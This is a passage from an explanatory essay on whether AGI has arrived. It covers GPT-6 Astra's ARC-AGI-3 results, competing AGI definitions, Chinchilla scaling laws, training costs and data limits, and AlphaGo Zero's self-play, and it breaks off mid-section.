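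The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes a harness as the software around a model that controls its tools and what it remembers between requests. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports Astra's scores with two harnesses. In the standard harness, which is the same for every company's model, the model carries forward only the notes it writes down. The other harness also keeps Astra's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long conversations. Across all reasoning settings, Astra scored between 17.5% and 62.7% with the standard harness and at least 96.7% with the other.

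The higher figure seems the fairer comparison with people, who could remember their reasoning from one move to the next. Researchers had earlier used a specially built harness to raise Claude Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on one game, but the same harness left it at 0% on another, which gave reason to be suspicious of harnesses. OpenAI's adapter, however, isn't specific to these games, and the 99.9% is an average over hidden games that the foundation deliberately made different from the public ones. The lower figure is still useful for comparing companies, and ARC Prize believes a future AGI should be able to manage with the standard harness.

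With its reasoning preserved, Astra also used fewer actions than the median successful person on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had wrongly expected AI to need many more actions than people even after it learned to win. Astra wrote itself notes in an algebra-like shorthand that recorded where objects were, how they interacted and which moves to make next.

Even so, ARC Prize says it is "not claiming that it is AGI", and said at the launch that a perfect score would not be proof of AGI. The games have fixed rules, definite goals and a narrow format, whereas in much of real life the rules change, other people react and nobody can say for certain when a task is finished. A high score is good evidence that a system can work out how a small, unfamiliar world operates, but weaker evidence that it could take over a struggling business or raise a child.

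The test also measures only part of what Chollet's definition requires. It counts moves made during a game but not prior training or practice, so Astra's enormous amount of training doesn't lower its score. The cost of a run doesn't affect the score either. The 99.9% run cost about $19,000 for what the paper lists as 55 games, or roughly $340 a game, while ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 per attempt plus $5 for each game they completed.

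The foundation also suspects that frontier models were trained on a great deal of material like its two earlier tests, because Google's Gemini 3 used those tests' colour codes in its reasoning although they weren't in the prompt. A developer could in principle generate millions of games like those in the current test and train on them. Hidden games that differ from the public ones make this harder, but they can't rule it out.

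### GPT-6 Astra by each definition

AGI Society compared Astra with a long list of proposed tests, from Turing's imitation game to one in which a robot enrols as a student, and noted that many had never been run on it. The five definitions above give different answers.

Universal intelligence can't be used to judge whether a system is generally intelligent, because nobody can compute Υ and no score is defined as passing. ARC-AGI-3 is similar in that an agent must learn from what happens in unfamiliar environments. But its environments are games that people chose because people find them interesting, whereas Legg and Hutter's equation would give nearly all the weight to far simpler environments.

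Astra's results are mixed under Chollet's definition. Once a game begins, Astra learns it in fewer moves than most people who succeed. But if its training counts as experience, it is much less efficient than a person, who reads only a tiny fraction as much. ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can, and results from one family of games can't show that a system has that ability across all skills.

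On the *Levels of AGI* grid, Astra is at least "Emerging" and may be "Competent". Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent* argues for the higher rating. That could be right, but the evidence is thin because most published scores don't include the percentile of skilled adults that the grid requires. Burnell and colleagues, at the company that devised the grid, say existing benchmarks don't cover the full breadth of human cognition and lack robust comparisons with people.

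Astra doesn't meet the definition in OpenAI's charter. OpenAI reports that it scored 41.4% on AutomationBench, a benchmark of professional work; 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam; and 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests the use of ordinary computer software. These scores are large improvements on earlier models, but they don't show that Astra outperforms people at most paid work, even excluding physical work. Rebecca Johnson of the University of Sydney told Information Age that OpenAI's own definitions "expose serious flaws" in the claims about Astra.

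On the ten-ability score, Astra would probably do better than GPT-5 on reasoning, given its ARC-AGI-3 result, and on working memory, since it found every item in OpenAI's test of recall from texts of up to about half a million tokens. But its network doesn't change as people use it, so it may still score zero on long-term memory storage. In that case its total could be at most 90%, and it wouldn't be an AGI by this definition however well it did on the other nine abilities.

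The way round this would be to count a model's notes as memory. In OpenAI's coding product, Codex, Astra can keep notes during a long session and search earlier parts that no longer fit in its context window. A model that could search yesterday's conversation this way could answer a question about it, and the tests by Hendrycks and colleagues are meant to measure what a system can do. They would probably call this another contortion, but people also keep diaries, and that isn't counted against them. A fairer test might be whether the notes work as well as memory over months, for skills as well as facts.

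AGI Society warns that, under every definition, an AGI has to have its abilities in one system. Combining the best results of several models would make almost any company's range of abilities look wider than it is. For example, OpenAI's solution to the Navier-Stokes problem came from an internal model stronger than Astra, which only helped to formalise and check it.

### The dispute over whether AGI has arrived

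People were announcing AGI long before Astra. Musser describes a 2023 essay in which Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig argued that it had already arrived, because the language models of the time could do things they had not been directly trained to do. Agüera y Arcas considers language an "AGI-complete" task, meaning that mastering it lets a machine take on an unlimited range of others. Language and reasoning are more separate in people, since patients who lose the ability to speak can still do mathematics or play chess. In early 2026 a comment in Nature made the stronger claim that human-level intelligence is already here, which requires a certain level of ability as well as the breadth that Agüera y Arcas and Norvig relied on.

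Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, called Astra's release the start of "the AGI era" and said, "For me personally, I do think we're there." On 6 September, Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, posted that "AGI has arrived". Neither gave a definition or a test, and both had a commercial interest in the claim. TechSpot (2026) thought Huang sounded like someone trying to sell more chips. Astra also didn't lead on every benchmark. In OpenAI's own table, it scored 57.2% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, while Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 65.0%.

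Forrester reports that Marcus replied within hours, saying Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions". But in a post quoted in gleem's *On Progress Toward AGI*, Marcus called the model, Astra, "pretty impressive". Marcus also felt vindicated that it builds symbolic models of the world, an approach Marcus had advocated for years despite considerable hostility.

Marcus prefers a list of ten tasks he drew up with Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher. They think a system that could do at least eight would be strong evidence of generality. Some tasks are everyday, such as following the plot of a new film or picking up a new video game. Others are professional, such as writing more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code. The list also includes writing Pulitzer-quality books, writing Oscar-quality screenplays and making Nobel-quality scientific discoveries.

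Only seven tasks remain without those three, so a system can't pass without doing at least one thing that almost no human can do. Forrester objects that several of the tasks look more like superintelligence than AGI, and accuses critics of moving the goalposts. The complaint has some merit, because Marcus also co-wrote, with many others, *A Definition of AGI*, which requires only the abilities of a well-educated adult. But the harder list is more relevant to the claim that neural networks will far surpass people.

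Two of the researchers who started the AGI movement also told Musser that they weren't satisfied. Ben Goertzel had been using Astra and found that it was faster than Goertzel but did nothing Goertzel couldn't do, and that it lacked a creative spark. This is a weak argument against AGI, because a machine that can do whatever an accomplished researcher asks of it, at greater speed, would meet several of the definitions above. It is a better argument against superintelligence. Joscha Bach objected that a truly intelligent system shouldn't need to consume the entire internet, and should learn better than people do from far less reading. Anyone who accepts Chollet's definition should take this objection seriously, though someone who cares only about what the finished system can do has less reason to.

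In March 2026, before Astra, Melanie Mitchell told Riley (2026), in *Reflections on AI from Melanie Mitchell, thinking human*, that people's general intelligence, to the extent they have it, comes more from living among others than from their individual minds. Mitchell also thought that language models did not yet have the kind of world model needed to deal with novelty. Astra's notes on ARC-AGI-3 are evidence against this second view for small artificial worlds, but not yet for the real world. Mitchell's view of how to measure machine cognition has held up better. In Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026), Mitchell argues that researchers lack adequate methods and should borrow from psychologists who study babies and animals, which also can't be assumed to think like adult humans.

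Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales offered Information Age a simpler challenge, promising to eat a hat if nobody found "trivial things that an eight-year-old can do that Astra fails at". Someone will probably find such a failure, but it would refute only the claim that Astra matches people at everything. Most definitions of AGI allow some gaps.

Much of this dispute would disappear if people said which definition of AGI they were using. Systems that could attempt almost any task in text existed years before Astra, but the evidence of September 2026 doesn't show that any system can replace most workers or goes on learning as people do. People also disagree about how well Astra's skill at games with fixed rules carries over to messier work, which is a factual question that better definitions won't settle.

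### Whether intelligence is one quantity

Kelly (2017), in *The AI Cargo Cult*, disputes the assumption that minds can be ranked by intelligence. Kelly describes intelligence as a mixture of many kinds of thinking that differs from one mind to another. A squirrel can remember where it put several thousand acorns, which no person could do. Nobody can rank a parrot, a dolphin and an octopus by intelligence, and Kelly concludes that "smarter than humans" is a meaningless concept. Kelly also expects no machine to be best at everything, because engineers face trade-offs too.

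Brock makes a more technical objection, based on a 1997 paper by the psychologist Joel Michell. An attribute is a quantity only if its amounts can be added as well as put in order. Length qualifies, because two one-metre planks laid end to end are as long as one two-metre plank. An IQ score shows only how far someone is from the average of a reference group, so a person with an IQ of 140 doesn't have twice the intelligence of a person with an IQ of 70. Brock compares IQ to the Mohs scale of hardness, which ranks minerals by which one scratches which. Corundum is one step above topaz and about twice as hard, while diamond is one step above corundum and about four times as hard.

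The traditional account of general intelligence comes from the psychologist Charles Spearman, who noticed in 1904 that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. He proposed that a common factor, g, influences performance on all of them. In people, a single factor typically accounts for 40 to 60% of the variation in test scores.

Language models show the same pattern more strongly. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, collected the scores of 39 models on 14 benchmarks. Nineteen of the models had complete results on five tests of knowledge, mathematics, programming and science. The weighted total of those five scores that best captured the differences between models accounted for 90% of the variation, compared with roughly 20% if the tests had been unrelated. An earlier study by Ilić and Gignac found 66% across 591 models.

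Part of this is due to progress, because newer models score higher than older ones on nearly every test. When Krakauer removed the effect of release date, the figure fell to 77%, which is still high. Other possible causes are that the models learn from much the same text and that companies work to improve their scores on the same well-known benchmarks. The common factor may also be weakening. On four of the tests, it explained 92% of the variation among models released from March 2023 to March 2024, but 64% among those released from September 2024, when models trained to reason at length pulled ahead in hard mathematics. The later group had only four models, though, so the fall could be due to chance.

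These correlations answer part of Kelly's objection. "More capable" is a useful description of language models, because a model that is better at mathematics is usually better at programming and science too. The correlations would be weaker if the sample included chess engines and protein predictors, which excel at one task and can't attempt the others. A common factor also doesn't prove a common cause. The psychologist Godfrey Thomson showed that a common factor can appear when tests merely draw on overlapping sets of smaller abilities.

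Brock's objection still holds. Krakauer scored the models on a scale from 0 to 100, with GPT-4 at 58. Llama 2 70B Chat, the weakest of the 19 models, scores 0 but can hold a conversation. The scores are therefore not amounts of intelligence, and a score of 100 does not mean a model has twice as much of it as a model at 50.

Minds can be compared task by task, without any such scale. If one system does at least as well as another on every task and better on some, it is more capable, however intelligence is defined. The usual definition of superintelligence relies on this kind of comparison, field by field. Kelly's squirrel example shows that such comparisons often produce no overall winner. Whether one machine could outperform people at nearly everything therefore depends on what machines can do, and the concept of intelligence doesn't rule it out.

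The claim that very large neural networks could "far exceed" human ability is best understood as a claim about their margins over people in many separate fields. Some fields have natural units for measuring this, such as errors per thousand diagnoses or the time taken to find a proof. A machine can have a large lead in one field and a small lead or none in another.

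## What making a network larger does

When developers give a language model more parameters and more text, it gets better at predicting text. Predicting text well takes a wide range of abilities, so for the most part the model also gets better at many other things, as the popular claim requires.

### Why one task produces many abilities

Guessing the next word at every point in every book in a library would take more than grammar. Grammar is enough to continue "The keys to the cabinet" with "are" rather than "is", but continuing "The capital of Mongolia is" requires knowing a fact. Suppose Ana leaves a letter in a drawer, Ben moves it to a shelf while she is out, and the next sentence begins "Ana came back and looked in the". The likely next word is "drawer", and guessing it correctly requires keeping track of what Ana believes. Continuing "17 × 23 =" requires multiplication.

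All of these guesses count towards the same loss. A model that can't multiply has roughly a one-in-ten chance of guessing each digit of a product, which gives a loss of about 2.3 on that digit, while a model that can multiply has a loss close to zero. Training adjusts the weights to lower the loss, so an ability that helps predict some part of the text can develop without any engineer asking for it.

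Larger networks develop more abilities. If only one token in 100,000 depends on multiplication, learning to multiply lowers the average loss by at most 2.3 ÷ 100,000, or 0.000023. Learning grammar lowers it much more, because grammar matters in every sentence. A small network has few weights, and training uses most of them on patterns that occur constantly, while a larger network has room left for rarer ones. Networks use the same weights for many purposes at once, so this account is simplified, but it explains why larger models acquire new kinds of skill as well as getting better at the old ones.

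Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, thinks most other techniques in modern AI only use what this process produces. His *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) describes the process as training a compressor, which is equivalent to training a predictor. A program that knows which words are likely can give them short codes and so store a text in fewer bits. To compress a very large and varied collection of text, the program has to use whatever regularities the text contains, including those of arithmetic and of people's behaviour.

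Agüera y Arcas's argument that language is "AGI-complete" rests on the same idea. People can put almost any intellectual problem into words, so a system that could continue every text correctly could solve almost any problem. This argument is convincing for a perfect predictor, but real models are imperfect. They can also lower their loss by memorising passages or picking up rules of thumb, so the loss alone doesn't show how a model got its answer.

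People can lose language and still reason, but a language model has to learn both from the same text. It is therefore probably weak at things people rarely write down, such as how hard to grip an egg, and its fluency is poor evidence that it reasons equally well.

### The scaling law of 2022

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, worked out how much a model's loss depends on its size and how much on its data. At DeepMind they trained more than 400 models, with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens. They then fitted this formula to the results:

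L = E + A/N^0.34 + B/D^0.28

- L is the loss per token at the end of training.
- N is the number of parameters, and D is the number of tokens in the training text.
- E = 1.69 is the loss that a perfect predictor would still have, because nobody can know exactly what a writer will put next.
- A/N^0.34, with A = 406.4, is the extra loss from having a network of limited size.
- B/D^0.28, with B = 410.7, is the extra loss from training on a limited amount of text.

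Chinchilla, the model Hoffmann and colleagues built to test their findings, has 70 billion parameters and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. The formula gives

L = 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163 = 1.94.

Training compute is roughly 6 × N × D operations, so ten times the parameters and ten times the tokens take a hundred times the compute. The result is

L = 1.69 + 0.038 + 0.086 = 1.81.

The same formula gives the other predictions in this table. Gopher is an earlier DeepMind model with four times as many parameters as Chinchilla.

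| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Compute (Chinchilla = 1) | Predicted loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | about 1 | 1.99 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 1 | 1.94 |
| Ten times the parameters only | 700 billion | 1.4 trillion | 10 | 1.89 |
| Ten times both | 700 billion | 14 trillion | 100 | 1.81 |
| A hundred times both | 7 trillion | 140 trillion | 10,000 | 1.75 |

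The amount of training text matters just as much as the size of the network, though the popular claim is mostly about size. Making a network larger without giving it more text brings only limited improvement. Even with infinitely many parameters, a network trained on Chinchilla's 1.4 trillion tokens would have a loss of about 1.85, which is worse than the loss of a network with 700 billion parameters and ten times the text.

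Companies had also been making their networks too large for the amount of text they trained them on. In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues, then working with OpenAI, recommended that a developer with ten times the compute make the network 5.5 times as large and use only 1.8 times as much text. Hoffmann and colleagues found that both should grow equally, by a factor of about 3.2. They traced much of the disagreement to a training setting that Kaplan's group had kept the same for every run, which made short runs perform worse than they could have. Chinchilla used the same compute as Gopher but scored 67.5% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects, which was over 7 points higher than Gopher's score.

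The constants in the formula turned out to be slightly wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, a paper from the research group Epoch AI, recovered 240 of the original results by reading the positions and colours of the dots in a published graph. The formula fitted them poorly. One reason was that Hoffmann and colleagues had rounded an exponent from 0.2849 to 0.28, and another was that their fitting program had stopped too early. The corrected formula is

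L = 1.82 + 482/N^0.348 + 2,085/D^0.366.

This gives Chinchilla a loss of 1.97, and a model with ten times the parameters and text 1.89. The improvement is about 0.09, where the original formula predicts 0.12. The corrected floor of 1.82 is also slightly above the 1.81 that the original formula predicts for the larger model, so if the correction is exactly right, no network of any size could reach that figure on this text. (The uncertainty in the floor is about 0.03, so this isn't certain.)

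The correction did not change the practical advice. The formula's original constants implied about 70 tokens per parameter, which contradicted the 20 that Chinchilla used, but the corrected constants imply about 20. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) tested the method against various changes and also confirmed the advice.

For a fixed training budget, training on twenty tokens per parameter gives the lowest loss. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that many developers train small models on far more text than this because small models are cheaper to run. The number of parameters is therefore a poor guide to how capable a model is.

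### How a small fall in loss can matter a great deal

The drop in loss from 1.94 to 1.81, which takes a hundred times as much compute, may matter more than its size suggests, because the loss is an average over all tokens and most tokens are easy to predict. A model can become much better at the few that depend on a calculation or a chain of reasoning while its average loss barely changes.

OpenAI's own figures, listed in overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), show how much a model's abilities can change as its loss falls. GPT-3.5, the model behind the first version of ChatGPT, had a loss of about 0.99. GPT-4 had a loss of about 0.91, and a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. A loss of 0.99 means the model gives the correct token a typical probability of 37%, and a loss of 0.76 means 47%. OpenAI measured these losses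 on its own program code, which is more predictable than ordinary text, so they can't be compared with the figures in the table.

That difference of ten percentage points compounds over a long passage. The better model's loss is lower by 0.23 per token, which adds up to 23 over a hundred tokens. Since e²³ is about ten billion, the better model gives a typical hundred-token passage of real code about ten billion times the probability that GPT-3.5 does.

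Errors in a long task build up in a similar way. If a task has 50 steps and a model gets each one right 95% of the time and can't correct mistakes, it finishes the task correctly about 8% of the time. At 99% per step, it succeeds about 60% of the time. A user would see the model go from useless to useful for the task, although its accuracy on each step rose by only four percentage points.

### Whether abilities appear suddenly

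The largest version of GPT-3 added three-digit numbers correctly about 80% of the time, while the next largest, with 13 billion parameters, did so less than 10% of the time. In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues, mostly at Google, collected many such cases and called these abilities "emergent", meaning that they were absent in smaller models and present in larger ones. If abilities do appear this way, nobody can rule out that the next model will have a dangerous or very useful ability that its predecessor lacked.

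Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo of Stanford replied in 2023 that the suddenness often comes from the scoring. If sums have five-digit answers and the marker gives credit only when every digit is right, a model that gets each digit right half the time will score 3%. At 80% per digit it will score 33%, and at 95% it will score 77%. The score jumps even though accuracy on each digit has improved steadily, and a marker who gave credit for each correct digit would have seen no jump.

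This seems right for many of the reported cases, but it is less reassuring than it sounds. Someone who needs a correct sum or a working program has no use for one that is 80% correct, so the model's usefulness still jumps. Knowing that the skill improves steadily helps only if somebody was measuring it in the right way beforehand.

Multiple-choice test scores are also hard to forecast, because they depend partly on how a model divides probability among the wrong options. Suppose a model gives the correct option a probability of 40%. It will answer correctly if it gives each of the three wrong options 20%, but incorrectly if it gives one of them 50%. The loss on the correct answer is the same in both cases, so a scaling law can predict a larger model's loss well and still leave its test score uncertain.

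A test can make progress look sudden at low scores and stalled at high ones. GPT-2 scored 32.4% on MMLU, where guessing gives 25%. According to Understanding AI, GPT-3 scored 43.9%, GPT-4 86.4% and GPT-4.1 90.2%. The jump from GPT-3 to GPT-4 looks like a breakthrough. The small gain after that looks like a plateau, but about 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a model can't score much above 93% by answering correctly, however much it improves.

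Scaling laws allow companies to forecast how well a larger model will predict text, but forecasts of what it will be able to do are still poor, and people find that out by trying it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes a fair remark by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a well-known writer on the dangers of AI, that nobody had predicted which abilities would arrive at which level of loss.

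### Training for scores and thinking for longer

Since about 2024, much of the progress has come from work that hardly changes the loss. Developers first train a model to predict text, which they call pretraining, and use reinforcement learning in later stages. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, says roughly that pretraining gives a model its knowledge and later training lets it access that knowledge.

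Three OpenAI models, GPT-4o, o1 and o3, had almost the same loss, between 0.902 and 0.904, but scored differently on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) gives their scores as 127, 142.5 and 149. GPT-4.5, a larger model, had a lower loss, about 0.876, but scored only 137, below o1 and o3, which had received far more reinforcement learning.

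These comparisons appear in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), an essay by Jared Kaplan, now Anthropic's chief science officer. The essay also includes the loss curve of Anthropic's Claude models. The curve falls over time, as OpenAI's does, but the two companies measure loss on different data and in different units, so only the shapes are comparable. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140. Kaplan was responding to Pachocki's proposal that companies agree to limit how low loss may go. He concluded that a model's loss tends to set a lower bound on its abilities but not an upper one.

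Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* estimates that about half of the progress in models whose weights anyone can download would have happened with no improvement in pretraining. Across the 19 models studied, those with the same pretraining loss gained 6.9 points a year on the index, while the best models gained 13.3. The share could be anywhere from 35% to 75%, and it may differ for the leading companies' private models. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on the index began to rise almost twice as fast in April 2024, around the time that companies turned to training other than pretraining.

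Developers can also increase the computation a model uses to answer a question. One method is to have the model write out its working, sometimes thousands of tokens, before it answers. Each token takes another pass through the network, so a hard problem gets more computation than an easy one, and the model can correct earlier mistakes as it goes. A cruder method is to make many attempts. If a model has a 5% chance of solving a problem and a verifier can recognise a correct solution, 50 independent attempts have a 92% chance of including one.

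gu-log's *AI Inference Costs Drop 5-10x Every Year* (2026) summarises the philosopher Toby Ord's concern that a company pays for training once and spreads the cost over all its users, but pays for thinking time on every use. If hard problems need more and more thinking, that expense won't go away.

So far, falling prices have more than made up for this. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026), Epoch AI estimated that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold each year on average. GPT-6 Astra's best run on ARC-AGI-3 cost $19,000. At that rate, the same score would cost about $1,500 after one year and $110 after two. *The Price of Progress* (2025) collects earlier estimates, which range from about 3-fold a year on one mathematics contest to 1,000-fold at some levels of performance. These declines apply to scores that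 models have already reached, and the first system to reach a new score can still be very expensive.

### Diminishing returns

By the 2022 formula, Chinchilla's loss is about 0.25 above the floor. A hundred times the compute brings that down to about 0.12, and another hundred times to 0.06. Each step takes a hundred times as much compute as the last and lowers the loss by about half as much, so returns on this measure diminish severely.

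Mukunda thinks that intelligence in general has diminishing returns, and gives the example of computer chips, where doubling the density takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. But chips kept improving enormously for decades because the industry kept hiring more researchers. Diminishing returns stop progress only when the inputs can't grow fast enough to make up for them.

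Better algorithms help by getting more out of the same compute. In December 2026 Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, disclosed that most of the Claude models released that year had used less than 10²⁶ operations in training. By the formula 6 × N × D, GPT-3 used about 3 × 10²³. These Claude models therefore had at most about 300 times GPT-3's compute, much less than outsiders had assumed, and Faisal reports that algorithms had improved faster than compute had grown. backslashN (2026) notes in *backslashN's Shortform* that the 10²⁶ limit includes reinforcement learning, and a commenter there adds that "most" leaves room for the largest models to have used more.

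Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* nevertheless calls compute "the key to AI progress". The two views can be reconciled because many new algorithms help little in small training runs and a lot in large ones, as Davidson (2026) explains in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*. Davidson gives a hypothetical example of a network design that makes training 1.1 times as efficient at 10²⁰ operations and 4 times as efficient at 10²⁵. A company without much compute would barely notice such an improvement and might never discover it. Researchers also need compute to run the experiments that lead to better algorithms.

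### Running out of text

In late 2024 Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, compared training data to fossil fuel, because there is only one internet and companies were using it up. Earlier that year, Epoch AI had estimated that the usable stock of public human-written text was about 300 trillion tokens, give or take a factor of three, and that developers would use it all between 2026 and 2032.

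Under the 2022 guidance of 20 tokens per parameter, a training run of 10²⁶ operations would use about 18 trillion tokens, or 6% of the stock of text. Using all 300 trillion would take a network of 15 trillion parameters and about 2.7 × 10²⁸ operations, 270 times McCandlish's figure. Companies that train small models on extra text will reach the limit sooner, and much of the stock is poor quality. Even so, the total quantity of text was probably not the main constraint for most of the 2026 Claude models.

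Developers can also stretch a limited supply of text. Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues found in 2023 that training on the same text up to about four times works almost as well as having new text. Models can also write training material, called synthetic data. A model that trains on its own unfiltered output learns its own mistakes, and unusual material gradually disappears from what it writes. Synthetic data works best where a program can check the results, as in mathematics and programming. Nobody has an equally good filter for history or literary criticism.

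In *AI is Now Smarter than Me*, the programmer George Hotz, blogging as geohot (2026), had expected progress to level off because the average text is mediocre, so a model that learns from it should be mediocre too. In November 2026, after the newest models had written better small pieces of code than he could, he called that reasoning "dumb". One programmer's change of mind isn't much evidence, but the original argument did overlook that after learning from text, a model can be trained further on problems with checkable answers.

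### Power, chips and money

A training run of 10²⁶ operations would cost roughly $140 million and use about 100 gigawatt-hours of electricity, assuming that each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, draws 1.4 kilowatts including its share of the cooling, and costs $2 an hour to rent. At that speed, the run would need about 70 million chip-hours. Data centres worldwide used about 485,000 gigawatt-hours in 2025, so one such run would use about 0.02% of that total.

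Most of the money therefore goes to experiments, models that are never released, and serving users. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. That is close to $40 billion a year, up from $433 million in 2023.

A run a hundred times larger would cost about $14 billion on the same assumptions. If it lasted 100 days, it would draw about four gigawatts, roughly the output of four large nuclear reactors. A leading company could probably manage that within a few years. Another factor of a hundred would cost $1.4 trillion and need 400 gigawatts, which isn't feasible without much better chips or algorithms. So larger runs alone could halve the excess loss about once more, but are very unlikely to halve it twice.

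Spending can't keep growing at its recent pace either. Anthropic's spending has been growing about fourfold each year. Two more years at that rate would take it from $40 billion to $640 billion, not far below the roughly $760 billion that Mukunda cites as the combined capital spending of Alphabet and other large technology companies.

Epoch AI reports that demand for AI chips still exceeds supply, though efficiency is improving. Over a year, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. The International Energy Agency projected in November 2026 that data centres would use about 1,000 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2030, roughly double the 2025 figure, with AI accounting for about three quarters of the increase. It expects delays in grid connections and shortages of memory, chip packaging and power equipment to hold back growth. These limits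 look more likely to slow the growth of AI than to stop it. They also affect companies that rely on reinforcement learning and long thinking times, which use the same chips.

### The doubts of late 2025 and what followed

By early 2025, many people thought that gains from pretraining were slowing. Caputo (2025) warned in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that governments were writing laws that assumed larger training runs were the way to better AI, just as growing evidence suggested that this approach might be "hitting a wall".

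Two of OpenAI's founding members also expressed doubts that autumn. Andrej Karpathy said in October that AGI was at least a decade away. *Did an OpenAI cofounder just pop the AI bubble?* (Roytburg, 2025) describes an interview in which Karpathy complained that companies were exaggerating what AI agents could do and said, "Overall, the models are not there." In November Sutskever argued that the "age of scaling", which had begun around 2020, was giving way to an age of research. He did not believe that a hundred times more scale would transform everything, and he thought that models generalised far worse than people.

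OpenAI's loss figures, published a year later, show that the sceptics were partly right. According to Mowshowitz, pretraining differed little between GPT-4, released in early 2023, and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later. Nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that period came from training after pretraining and from longer reasoning.

In early 2026 the loss began to fall faster. Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's figures in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for the research organisation METR. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year from February 2026, seven times as fast. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at a loss of 0.68 to 0.70. A company with a model at 0.76 would need about half a year to reach that range at the recent rate, compared with about three years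 at the old rate.

Ord suspects that the acceleration is partly an artefact. The figures come from a small set of OpenAI's own code, and newer models train more heavily on code, which could exaggerate their improvement. OpenAI also changed how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which may affect comparisons with the oldest models. But Ivanov measured open models on web pages, code and other material and got similar results on each, so the emphasis on code probably doesn't explain the whole change. It would also be odd for a mere artefact to coincide with the mathematical results of 2026. Raschka would like to see the same losses plotted against training compute, which would show how much of the fall came from larger runs and how much from better methods.

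Sutskever's view has held up fairly well. Pretraining improved again, which people who said it had hit a wall had not expected, but McCandlish's disclosure suggests that research contributed a great deal and that companies did not simply build everything a hundred times larger. If better algorithms brought the loss down, the progress in 2026 supports the case for neural networks more than it supports the idea that size is what matters.

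Karpathy's forecast is harder to judge, since the decade has nine years left. The criticism of agents soon began to look dated for programming. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 a month after the interview, and METR, in a passage that Ftrain reproduces, estimated that it could complete tasks that take a person nearly five hours, with a 50% success rate. A year later Hotz had one Claude model direct several others to build a server, which performed better than anything he could have written in a similar time. But when Epoch AI tried six leading models on its own staff's work in November 2026, none met the standard it expects of an employee.

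## How networks learn without human examples

According to the popular claim, large networks will learn independently. That can mean four different things:

- Learning without labels: language models do this when they predict text, but they still learn from what people wrote.
- Learning without human examples: the system never imitates a person's solution and learns only from scores.
- Learning without human-chosen tasks: the system also generates the problems it practises on.
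- Learning without stopping: the system's weights keep changing after its release, while people use it.

Researchers have built systems that learn without labels, examples or even set tasks, though people have always supplied something else. Getting systems to learn after release has proved harder.

### Self-play in AlphaGo Zero

AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, beat the champion Lee Sedol in March 2016. It had first learned to predict the moves of strong human players. In October 2017, *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, introduced AlphaGo Zero, which was given the rules but no human games. It started from random play and learned by repeating four steps.

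1. The network takes in a position and produces a probability for each move, along with a value between −1 and +1 that estimates who will win.

2. A search explores what might follow. It runs 1,600 simulated lines of play, which takes about 0.4 seconds. Each line favours moves that have turned out well so far and moves that the network rates highly but the search has rarely tried. When a line reaches a new position, the network evaluates it, and that value goes into the running average of every move that led there. Better moves collect more visits, and the program chooses its move according to the visit counts.

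3. The game ends, and the rules give the result: +1 for a win and −1 for a loss.

4. Training adjusts the weights so that the network's move probabilities come closer to the search's and its value comes closer to the result.

Suppose a position has three possible moves, to which the network gives probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, and a value of 0.1. The search visits them 200, 1,200 and 200 times, so its own probabilities are 12.5%, 75% and 12.5%. The player goes on to win. Leaving out a small term that keeps the weights from growing too large, the loss is

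(1 − 0.1)² − (0.125 ln 0.5 + 0.75 ln 0.3 + 0.125 ln 0.2) = 0.81 + 1.19 = 2.00.

To lower it, training raises the probability of the second move and the value of the position.

This works because the search usually finds better moves than the network does alone. A move can look good until the search finds a strong reply three moves later. The network learns to give the search's answer without searching, and the next search starts from a better network. Because the rules determine the game results, those results stop the process from merely reinforcing its own mistakes. Playing against itself also gives the program an opponent of its own strength at every stage, so it doesn't win or lose every game.

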